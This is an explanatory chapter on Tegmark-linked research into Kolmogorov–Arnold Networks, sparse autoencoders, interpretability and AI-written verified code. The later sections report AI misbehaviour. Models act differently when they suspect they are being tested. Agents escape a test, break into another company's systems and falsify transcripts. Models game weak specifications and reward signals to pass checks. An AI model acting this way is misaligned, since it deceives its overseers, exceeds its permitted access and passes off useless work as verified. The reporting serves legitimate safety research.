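By 2024 Tegmark's group was trying two ways to make neural networks understandable. It designed a new kind of network that people could read as a set of curves, and used sparse autoencoders to translate the activations of ordinary language models into concepts. The new network became popular, mostly for scientific problems. The work on autoencoders mattered more for AI safety, and its main finding was negative.

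### Every function from curves and sums

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold Network, which learns a whole curve on each connection where an ordinary network learns one number. Ziming Liu, Tegmark's doctoral student, was the first author. They started from a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Take any continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1. One can always write it using only addition and continuous functions of a single variable:

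f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁),

where each s is also a sum, of one function of x₁, another of x₂, and so on up to xₙ.

Multiplication seems to need a function of two variables, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can multiply x and y by computing x + y and x − y, applying s²/4 to the first and −s²/4 to the second, and adding the results. Tegmark's 2016 argument about small networks uses the same identity, xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

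Machine learning researchers had long known the theorem and mostly ignored it, because the one-variable functions it provides can be hopelessly jagged, even fractal. Liu's group hoped to avoid this by adding layers. For example, the function

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

is easy in three layers (squares, then sines, then an exponential) but may have no smooth version in the theorem's two. They also assumed that most functions in science are smooth and made of simple parts. They called this a physicist's attitude, caring more about typical cases than about the worst ones, and it is the same assumption that Tegmark made about deep and cheap learning.

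### How a KAN works

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and each neuron adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own learned function, and the neurons only add up the results.

The curves are **splines**, made of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The computer stores each spline as a sum of small bumps along the axis, and training adjusts the height of each bump. A cubic spline over five intervals needs eight heights, so a KAN has about eight times as many parameters as an ordinary network with the same connections. Liu's group argued that a KAN usually needs far fewer connections.

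A spline becomes more accurate when its intervals get shorter. The group first trained each KAN with splines that had a few long intervals, then fitted finer splines to the learned curves and continued training. By their theorem, doubling the number of intervals should cut the error by a factor of 16, however many variables the function has.

By an older estimate for functions with no special structure, halving the error on a function of 100 variables takes about 34 million times as many parameters. For a KAN, it should take only 19 per cent more. But the theorem assumes that somebody has already found a smooth way to write the function as a KAN. It also doesn't account for limited training data. With 1,000 training examples, one of the group's networks did best with a grid of around 50 intervals, and got worse on new examples as the grid became finer.

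### From a trained network to a formula

The group gave the example of a user who has a table of data but doesn't know the formula behind it, exp(sin(πx) + y²).

1. The user trains a KAN with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output. A penalty on large curves, and on spreading the work over many of them, pushes the unnecessary ones towards zero.
2. The program deletes nodes whose curves are nearly flat at zero. Four of the five middle nodes go, which leaves three curves.
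3. The user recognizes the curves as a sine, a parabola and an exponential, or asks the program for suggestions. For each, the program finds the numbers a, b, c and d that make c·f(ax + b) + d fit the curve best.
4. Training continues on these few numbers alone. If the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the formula is right.

The program then prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

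AI Feynman, the group's earlier formula-finding program, either found a formula or failed. A KAN gives the user curves to examine before a formula is found, and these can be useful even where no simple formula exists. But the user has to recognize the curves, which is easy with three and practically impossible with thousands.

### Fitting functions and classifying knots

Liu and colleagues first compared KANs with ordinary networks on five functions that they knew had smooth KAN versions, including one with 100 variables. The KANs' errors fell almost as fast as the theory predicted, while the ordinary networks soon stopped improving. They then tried 15 special functions from mathematics and physics without knowing what shape of network would suit them. KANs again made smaller errors than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. On the Jacobian elliptic functions, the best KAN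 had a typical error of 0.00013 and the ordinary network 0.00065. On the formulas from Feynman's lectures, however, the two did about equally well, perhaps because those formulas are too easy.

The best-known example is from knot theory. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a number that stays the same however one bends the loop. In 2021 DeepMind and several mathematicians trained an ordinary network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The prediction depended mostly on three of the 17, and this led the mathematicians to a new theorem. That network had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78 per cent of the time. Liu's group reached 81.6 per cent with a KAN of about 200 parameters, and could see in a plot which inputs mattered. The group also used KANs to search for relations among the invariants without specifying which one to predict,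 and found ones that mathematicians already knew.

It is impressive that 200 parameters were enough. But the group already knew the result, so the example can't show how often a KAN would help mathematicians find results they don't already know.

### Enthusiasm and an old objection

Other researchers began publishing their own versions of KANs within weeks. *KAN 2.0* (2024), the group's August follow-up, cites work by others on nuclear binding energies and medical images. By November, *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) listed versions for graphs, time series and molecular dynamics. Many versions replaced the splines with other families of curves, such as wavelets. ICLR accepted the original paper for its 2025 conference. The group acknowledged in the abstract of the published version of *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that KANs train slowly and that this would need to be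 fixed.

Critics objected that a KAN is an ordinary network in another form. This is easiest to see with curves made of straight pieces. Suppose that a connection's curve stays at 0 until x = 1, rises with slope 2 until x = 3, and then stays level. One can write it as

2 max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 3).

An ordinary network computes exactly this when it sends x to two neurons with different thresholds and combines their outputs with weights 2 and −2. So a KAN of this kind is an ordinary network with many more neurons, and the designer fixes their thresholds in advance.

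Liu's group had acknowledged this, writing that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs" (multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary kind of network). Two networks that can compute the same functions may still differ in how well they train and how easily people can interpret them, so the objection doesn't settle whether KANs have practical advantages.

### Fairer comparisons

The group had mainly compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, which favors KANs because evaluating a spline takes far more arithmetic than multiplying by a weight. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) reports that a KAN with 813,000 parameters needs 52.9 million operations to process a small image, while an ordinary network of almost the same size needs 1.63 million.

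Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang of the National University of Singapore ran the best-known comparison of KANs and ordinary networks in July 2024, holding either the number of parameters or the number of operations equal. Ordinary networks did better on images, text, audio and standard machine learning datasets, while KANs did better only at representing formulas. When the researchers gave the ordinary network's neurons spline-shaped responses, it matched or beat the KANs there too, so the advantage came from the splines rather than their placement in the network. Contrary to what Liu's group had found, KANs in their test also forgot earlier tasks faster than ordinary networks did when learning several in a row.

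Some results are more favorable to KANs. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) reports that KANs were several percentage points more accurate than ordinary networks on tabular data, though they used more operations for the same number of parameters. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a faster design that reads its functions from stored tables. These functions take more than one variable, so the design departs somewhat from the original theorem. On a general test function, it needed up to six times fewer operations than an ordinary network of equal accuracy.

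Researchers have also tried KANs in language models, in the layers that hold most of the parameters. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) compares several versions. Two of them keep both of the layer's large ordinary multiplications and change only the function between them, so the number of operations per word fragment stays within about 1 per cent of the original 2.36 million. The computation stays manageable only because these versions retain nearly all of the network that the KAN was meant to replace.

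No AI company has said that its large language models use KAN layers. In 2026, KANs are used mostly in science and engineering. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which has about 300 references, cites recent uses in predicting how floating structures move and in solving the equations for how matter clumps under gravity, a subject close to Tegmark's earlier work. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites uses in robotics. Interpretability researchers have shown much less interest. A 128-page review by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, has about one page on KANs.

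### How a sparse autoencoder works

A chatbot's network won't reduce to a readable set of curves, so most interpretability researchers try to understand the networks that companies already use. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is **superposition**: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

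A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list, where each item is a direction. Training penalizes it for copying the activation badly and for using too much of the list:

cost = (squared copying error) + λ × (sum of the amounts used).

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the list holds three items: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could copy the activation perfectly with 3 of the first item and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first choice and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single item. The autoencoder would use 4.95 of it instead of 5, because this reduces the penalty by slightly more than it adds in copying error. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the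 largest items.

Training also adjusts the items until a handful can approximate almost any activation. Researchers or a language model then read the passages in which an item is most active and name it. In 2023 Anthropic and another team showed that many items have clear meanings. Within a year researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters, and Tegmark's group had used SAEs to find the circles that represent days and months.

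### What the autoencoders left out

An SAE never copies activations perfectly. In October 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark studied the part that SAEs miss, which they called dark matter. They could predict about half of it from the original activation with a simple linear formula, so it was not just random noise that could be ignored. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that making SAEs larger won't solve the problem.

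A 2025 paper, on which Tegmark was the last author, was more encouraging. Many SAEs contain "dense" items, which are active on much of the text even though each item is supposed to be active only rarely. Researchers suspected that these were faults of the training method. The group removed the dense items' directions from a model's activations, trained new SAEs on the rest, and got far fewer dense items. So the model itself seems to use these directions often. Some track the position in a text, and others track how uncertain the next word is.

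Neither paper settled whether SAEs were useful. Researchers had usually judged an SAE by how well it reconstructed a model's activations, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence that its features are the concepts the model uses.

### Testing whether they are useful

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on a practical task, training probes. If an SAE has separated a model's concepts, a probe should need only a few of the SAE's features to detect a given concept, and this should help most when the data are poor.

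They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether a sentence is grammatical. They recorded the activations of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at the end of each text. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations, including plain logistic regression. They later repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1.

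Kantamneni's group simulated a researcher choosing among tools. For each task, they tried every available method on validation data, picked the best, and scored it on separate test data. They did this both with and without SAE probes among the choices. Using separate test data kept SAEs from scoring higher merely because the group had tried many and reported the luckiest result.

| Condition | What the group changed | Effect of SAE probes |
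|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced | Slightly worse |
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Uneven classes | "Yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed texts | Other languages, altered names | Often worse |

(In the last two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the group compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

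In one failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had an item that seemed well suited to it. Given one text with the phrase and one without, the item ranked them correctly 99 per cent of the time. After translation into French, that fell to 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The item was labelled "mentions of living rooms", but it responded to the English words and hardly at all to the idea.

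Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledged that one of their own results had nearly misled them. Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use every word of a text instead of only the last. When the group tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to use every word as well.

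Something similar happened when they used an SAE to inspect a well-known grammar dataset. One item kept flagging sentences that the dataset's labels called grammatical, and many of them were in fact wrong. By a vote of three language models, a quarter of the labels were mistaken. This looked like a success for SAEs until the group found that logistic regression flagged the same kind of sentences. (The SAE item was still better at classifying the mislabelled ones.)

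The study covers only one use of SAEs, and the group described it as a single data point. SAEs may be more useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, since a probe can find only what its training examples describe. Still, the result is convincing because the researchers had based earlier work on SAEs and had good reason to want a different answer. Kantamneni and Engels led the project, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind directed it. Tegmark had a modest role, advising and editing the paper along with Senthooran Rajamanoharan.

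### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less work into SAEs, mainly because of its own experiment on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Simple probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of request they had not seen in training. SAE probes did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team thought SAEs missed some concepts and captured others only roughly. It doubted they would transform the field and suspected researchers had put too much effort into them, though it did not call them useless. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this experiment and the one with Tegmark's group, so the two results are not fully independent.

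In December 2025 the team went further. Nanda, Engels (by then writing with the DeepMind team) and six others wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks. They would work directly on safety problems and measure progress by results on today's models. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced him.

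*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes that study. Anthropic ran the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It never misbehaved, but in over 80 per cent of the scenarios its output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some of them it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Steering in random directions had neither effect. Subtracting one activation from another is nearly as simple as the method Marks and Tegmark had used for truth in 2023, and it needs no long list of concepts.

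Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new version. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on neurons too early. He thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers don't need SAEs to untangle neurons, and the outlook for interpretability is much better. But Henry points out that Goodfire's figures for the largest models come from preliminary checks and a hand-picked portion of one network.

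### Whether interpretability can guarantee anything

Tegmark has said that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial. For interpretability to provide such a proof, researchers would need a complete account of what a network computes, because a dangerous mechanism could be in whatever part they left out. An SAE that explains most of a model's activity can be a great help to somebody looking for a problem, but it can't establish that there is none, because the problem could be in the remaining dark matter.

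Nanda has drawn the same distinction. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a post in which Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". He doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, which is worthwhile as long as it sometimes catches what the others miss.

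Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's list of items with ordinary English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions are far easier to read than a list of numbers, but training doesn't directly reward them for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

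In a real emergency, investigators may have no access to such tools. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR couldn't run the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry, who builds activation probes, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.

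Barez and colleagues ask in their review whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most important failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. SAEs trained twice on the same activations can produce different lists of features, which makes it hard to argue that either list shows the features the model itself uses. Barez and colleagues also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give people false confidence. Bengio, Tegmark's ally on the pause letter, was one of their senior advisers.

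In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote the goal of fully explaining neural networks, announced that its priorities had changed too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

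This makes interpretability more urgent, but as a way to monitor models and investigate incidents. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. The company runs these monitors on its models in everyday use but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

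## 2024 to 2026: using AI to write formally verified software

The 2023 manifesto on provable safety depended on turning what an AI has learned into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark's group first tried to extract such code from trained networks, which worked on toy problems. From mid-2024, the group instead had a language model write the proof, and in later work the program too, and used a checker to accept or reject the result. AI systems have become very good at this, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

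### Extracting programs from trained networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built on the toy example from Tegmark's 2023 talk, in which a network learned to add binary numbers. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. At each step, the network computes a new memory from the old one and the next item, and then computes an output from the memory. MIPS turns such a network into Python like this:

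1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify it. Many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, so the program rewrites the weights in a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Look for clusters in the memory. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded memories fall into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turn out to be the digit to write down and the carry.
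4. List which cluster follows which for every possible input, and find a short formula that reproduces the list. For harder formulas on whole numbers, MIPS borrows the brute-force search from AI Feynman.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

The program for addition uses the method children learn at school, adding each column and carrying when the total is too big. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the program was full of constants such as 198 and 483 before the simplification step. The simplified version just stores five numbers and adds them.

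MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to work out each rule from a short example, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. But all 62 were tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, and Michaud and colleagues pointed out that their test could never show that MIPS was better than a language model.

The method has trouble with larger networks. If the memory holds b bits, it has 2^b clusters, and MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bits: 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS also fails when a network stores a quantity on a continuous scale, because then there are no clusters. The largest memory in the study had 81 numbers, while a single layer of the largest Llama-2 has 8,192. The group listed transformers and much larger networks as future work. In 2025, Michaud and Tegmark found that a skill often isn't confined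 to particular parts of a network, which made extraction from a language model look even harder.

### DafnyBench

A language model can write code without anyone extracting it, but somebody still has to prove the code correct. Dafny, the language the group had used to check its addition program, does much of the proving automatically but often needs hints.

Suppose a program computes 1 + 2 + … + n with a loop, and its specification requires the answer n(n + 1)/2. Dafny can't try every n. It needs an **invariant**, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs. Here the invariant is that the total after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both are zero. The next pass adds i + 1, and

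i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

so the invariant is still true after i + 1 passes. After n passes, it gives the required answer. Dafny can do this algebra, but people usually have to think of the invariant.

In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could write the invariants and other hints that Dafny needs to verify a program. They collected 782 verified programs, most of them from GitHub, and deleted the hints without marking where they had been. A model had ten attempts at each program to restore them, and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. It could not change the specification or tell Dafny to skip the check.

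Claude 3 Opus did best, with 67.8 per cent. Dafny could verify 26.9 per cent of the programs without hints, so the model's own contribution was smaller than its score. The best models got about 54 per cent on the first try and hardly improved after the fifth, so they made little use of the error messages. The group also warned that models might have seen the GitHub programs in training.

Two verification researchers joined Tegmark's project as co-authors: Chuyue Sun of Stanford and Md Rakib Hossain Misu of the University of California, Irvine. They had each led work on one of the two small collections that DafnyBench incorporated.

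### The vericoding benchmark

DafnyBench gives models an existing program, but in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models only a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof. They called this **vericoding**, in contrast to "vibe coding", where somebody describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs. Eight of the 13 authors worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation, and the other five, including Tegmark, were at MIT.

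The benchmark, released in September 2025, has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny, and 2,334 in Verus. Mathematicians also use Lean to check proofs, and Verus is a tool for verifying programs in the popular language Rust. The group adapted the specifications from existing tests and software manuals, often by having a language model translate them from one language into another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained. Models had five attempts at most tasks and ten at a set of tasks involving arithmetic with very large numbers.

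| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The headline figures are in the middle column, and they are higher than a user of any one model would have got. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38 per cent. Giving the models a plain-English description as well made no significant difference.

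The group also ran the newer models on DafnyBench and reported that success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in just over a year. The first figure is for one model in 2024, and the second combines the results of seven models in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 alone got 89 per cent, which is still impressive, with about two thirds fewer failures than the 2024 model.

### A worked example: adding binary numbers

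One of the benchmark's tasks is again binary addition. It begins with two definitions. A list is a valid bit string if every item is 0 or 1. The value of a list is its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, so the ones digit comes first. The list [1, 1, 0] has the value 1 + 2 = 3, and [1, 0, 1] has the value 1 + 4 = 5.

The specification has two parts:

- Precondition: both inputs are valid bit strings.
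- Postcondition: the output is a valid bit string, and its value is the sum of the two inputs' values.

The space for the program is blank. A model might fill it with a loop that adds each column and carries. For 3 + 5, the columns give 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, then 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The program writes 0 and carries 1 each time, then writes the last carry, giving [0, 0, 0, 1], or 8.

For the proof, the model needs an invariant. After i columns,

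(value of the digits written so far) + 2^i × carry = (value of the first i digits of one input) + (value of the first i digits of the other).

After two columns of the example, the left side is 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. The right side is also 4, because the first two digits of one input are worth 3 and those of the other are worth 1. The equation stays true because, in each column, the two digits and the old carry add up to the new digit plus twice the new carry. Once the program has written the final carry, the equation becomes the postcondition.

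The checker accepts any program with a valid proof and rejects one that is wrong for even a single pair of inputs. It would also accept [0, 0, 0, 1, 0] as the answer to 3 + 5, since an extra zero at the end doesn't change the value. It would accept a correct program that took a billion years to run, because the specification sets no limit on running time.

### Why the three languages are hard to compare

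The same task takes more work in some languages than in others. In Dafny, the digits are ordinary whole numbers and an automatic solver does most of the algebra. In Verus, they are 8-bit numbers, as in real Rust programs, so the proof must also show that no sum gets too large to store. A Lean proof usually must spell out more of the reasoning, and the group suspected that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

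In Lean, the function that computes a list's value is an ordinary function, so a program can call it on both inputs, add the results and convert the sum back to binary. Dafny and Verus don't allow this, because their version of the function exists only for the specification.

The sets of tasks differ too, and some specifications lost conditions in translation. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) objected that specifications in one language might require only a trivial safety check while those in another required a full proof of correctness. Their benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding routes through a network, and experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9 per cent in Dafny and 11.7 per cent in both Verus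 and Lean.

Dafny was easier for these models than Verus or Lean, but the gap between Verus and Lean depended on the model. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that easy tasks had inflated the scores on the vericoding benchmark. They were right that it mostly tested short programs, as Bursuc and colleagues themselves noted that its tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code.

### Useless programs that pass

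A task that the vericoding benchmark took from an earlier collection was supposed to require a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Given [5, 3, 5], it should return [3, 5]. The specification required the output to be in order, and added this condition for every number x:

x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output.

One model returned an empty list every time and proved that this was correct. An empty list is sorted. It also meets the "if and only if" condition, because no number is in it and no number occurs in it exactly once, so both halves are false for every x. The author should have separately required that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which an empty list does not, and that no number occur twice.

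The task file included an example of the right behaviour, but in a comment, which the checker ignored. Running that example as a test would have shown that the program was wrong. Ordinary tests are therefore still useful for checking a specification.

Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems when they inspected a random sample of successful solutions. Roughly 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poor translations. In about a quarter of these solutions, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

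A model can also cheat outright by making Dafny assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or by changing the postcondition to one that is always true. The group's software blocked these tricks. The researchers had also expected a model to comment out the specification so that the checker would skip it, but none did.

Weak specifications cause more damage when a model trains on them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, describes training a small open model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program. The model's average score on unseen tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but some of the programs Tan read exploited weak specifications. One task about packing required only that the answer not be negative, and the model had learned to return 0. Another specification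 contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan had another language model rate the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that seemed faithful and not too easy. On these, the small model's score peaked at 24.7 per cent and then fell to 9.7 per cent. A later version reached 31.1 per cent, but its model had about four times as many parameters and four attempts per task instead of one, so it's hard to know how much the improved training helped. Tan deserves credit for examining the 58 per cent figure more closely.

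Even a correct specification can leave out something that matters in practice. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes solve tasks in AlgoVeri and VERINA, another Lean benchmark, with programs whose running time grows exponentially. Zhao's group had tried to prevent solutions like these by having a language model check whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. The check cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny from 55.8 to 40.3 per cent.

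### Scores by late 2026

Most of the figures above were out of date within months. The table compares some of them with later results. It also includes PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, to show how AI performance in mathematics changed over the same period.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 Lean tasks | 15.3%, Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | All proved or refuted, EasyProver, October 2026 | The program was already written |
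| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks in Lean | 23.4%, GPT-5.3 Codex | 62.3%, Goedel-Code-Prover | Another model had written the program |
| VeriContest, 1,007 Rust problems | 13.95%, GPT-5.5, May 2026 | All proved, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | More attempts, and Lean in place of Verus |
| PutnamBench, 672 mathematics problems | Over 50%, Seed-Prover, August 2025 | All proved, Claude Opus 5, October 2026 | A general model replaced a specialized one |

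*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system built around Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. A main agent splits a proof into smaller statements and gives each to another agent, which can split it again. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. The system also proved that some of the VERINA statements were false, which is a useful way to find mistakes in a specification.

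Models seem to do much better when they work as agents, which can run the checker and revise their proofs. According to *Eureka* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proved only 10.6 per cent of VERINA when it had to write complete proofs without feedback, even with 128 tries at each. Four agent systems each proved at least 84.7 per cent, though some may also have used stronger models. Ordinary coding agents can now do well without special proof tools. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks from real Lean projects.

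The best evidence on cost comes from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 proved 1,325 theorems about 1,007 programs. The work took 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. The researchers work at the company that makes the verifier, but Lean's checker accepted every proof. The switch from Verus to Lean was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when working in the original Verus format.

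These programs are still short. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test by translating Rust solutions to programming puzzles into Lean, including the ways their arithmetic can overflow. EasyProver proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements within half an hour each. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a success rate of 28 per cent on the hardest part of a newer Dafny benchmark.

### From exercises to software people use

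Tan's thesis also introduced Dalek Bench, which is much closer to real work. It is based on a project to verify parts of curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. The project translates the Rust code into Lean and proves that the translated functions are correct. Dalek Bench turns this into 190 tasks, with 4,933 supporting statements to prove. A model has to find and use the project's own definitions and earlier results. In May 2026 Tan described the first results as weak, but they may no longer be, because the provers improved considerably over the following months.

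Formally verified software is already in use, mostly in small, critical components. Tan's examples include Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for deciding who may access what, which Cloudflare and MongoDB also use. Cedar's engineers wrote an exact description of the language in Lean, and they test, rather than prove, that the Rust version customers run matches it. Microsoft and Amazon also use Verus, and Serbanuta's company has applied its verifier to code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026.

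Whole applications are much rarer. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) notes that Lean has no complete applications to practise on, so it uses AI agents to translate programs into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build an entire verified project. It counts a project as a success only if the agent proves every specification, because a high share of proved specifications might mean only that most were easy.

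Machine-checked mathematics has an advantage here, because the theorem is often what people wanted. The advantage shrinks when the theorem bears on something in practical use. If an AI found a new attack on a family of encryption methods and Lean checked the proof, cryptographers would still have to work out whether the attack breaks the encryption people use, because the theorem wouldn't be about any particular product.

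A proof file can also change a statement's meaning without changing its wording. In Lwin's example, the file redefines "greatest" to mean only "a member of the set", which makes it easy to prove that 2 is the greatest number in {1, 2, 3}. Lwin's system looks for such redefinitions and has a second agent review each proof.

### How the 2023 forecast has held up

EasyProver's agents split up long proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro had expected language models to do. DafnyBench estimated in 2024 that verifying code could easily take more than ten times as much human work as writing it. The paper predicted that AI would push the cost of verification towards zero, and for short programs it has nearly fallen that far, to $1.20 a proof.

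The larger plan, to replace neural networks with code that people could prove things about, has gone badly. The systems that now write the proofs are themselves large neural networks, and nobody has verified them. This doesn't matter for an individual proof, because the checker catches the mistakes.

Tegmark knew in 2014 that specifications would be the difficulty. In VeriContest's tests in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain-English description 92 per cent of the time but a correct specification only 48 per cent of the time. Serbanuta's group then solved the proof task completely, using the specifications that came with the benchmark. If people let AI write the specifications too, they need some way to check that it has understood what they want, and a proof can't do that. The tasks were also programming puzzles with clear right answers, and nobody has a comparable test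 for "safe for humans".

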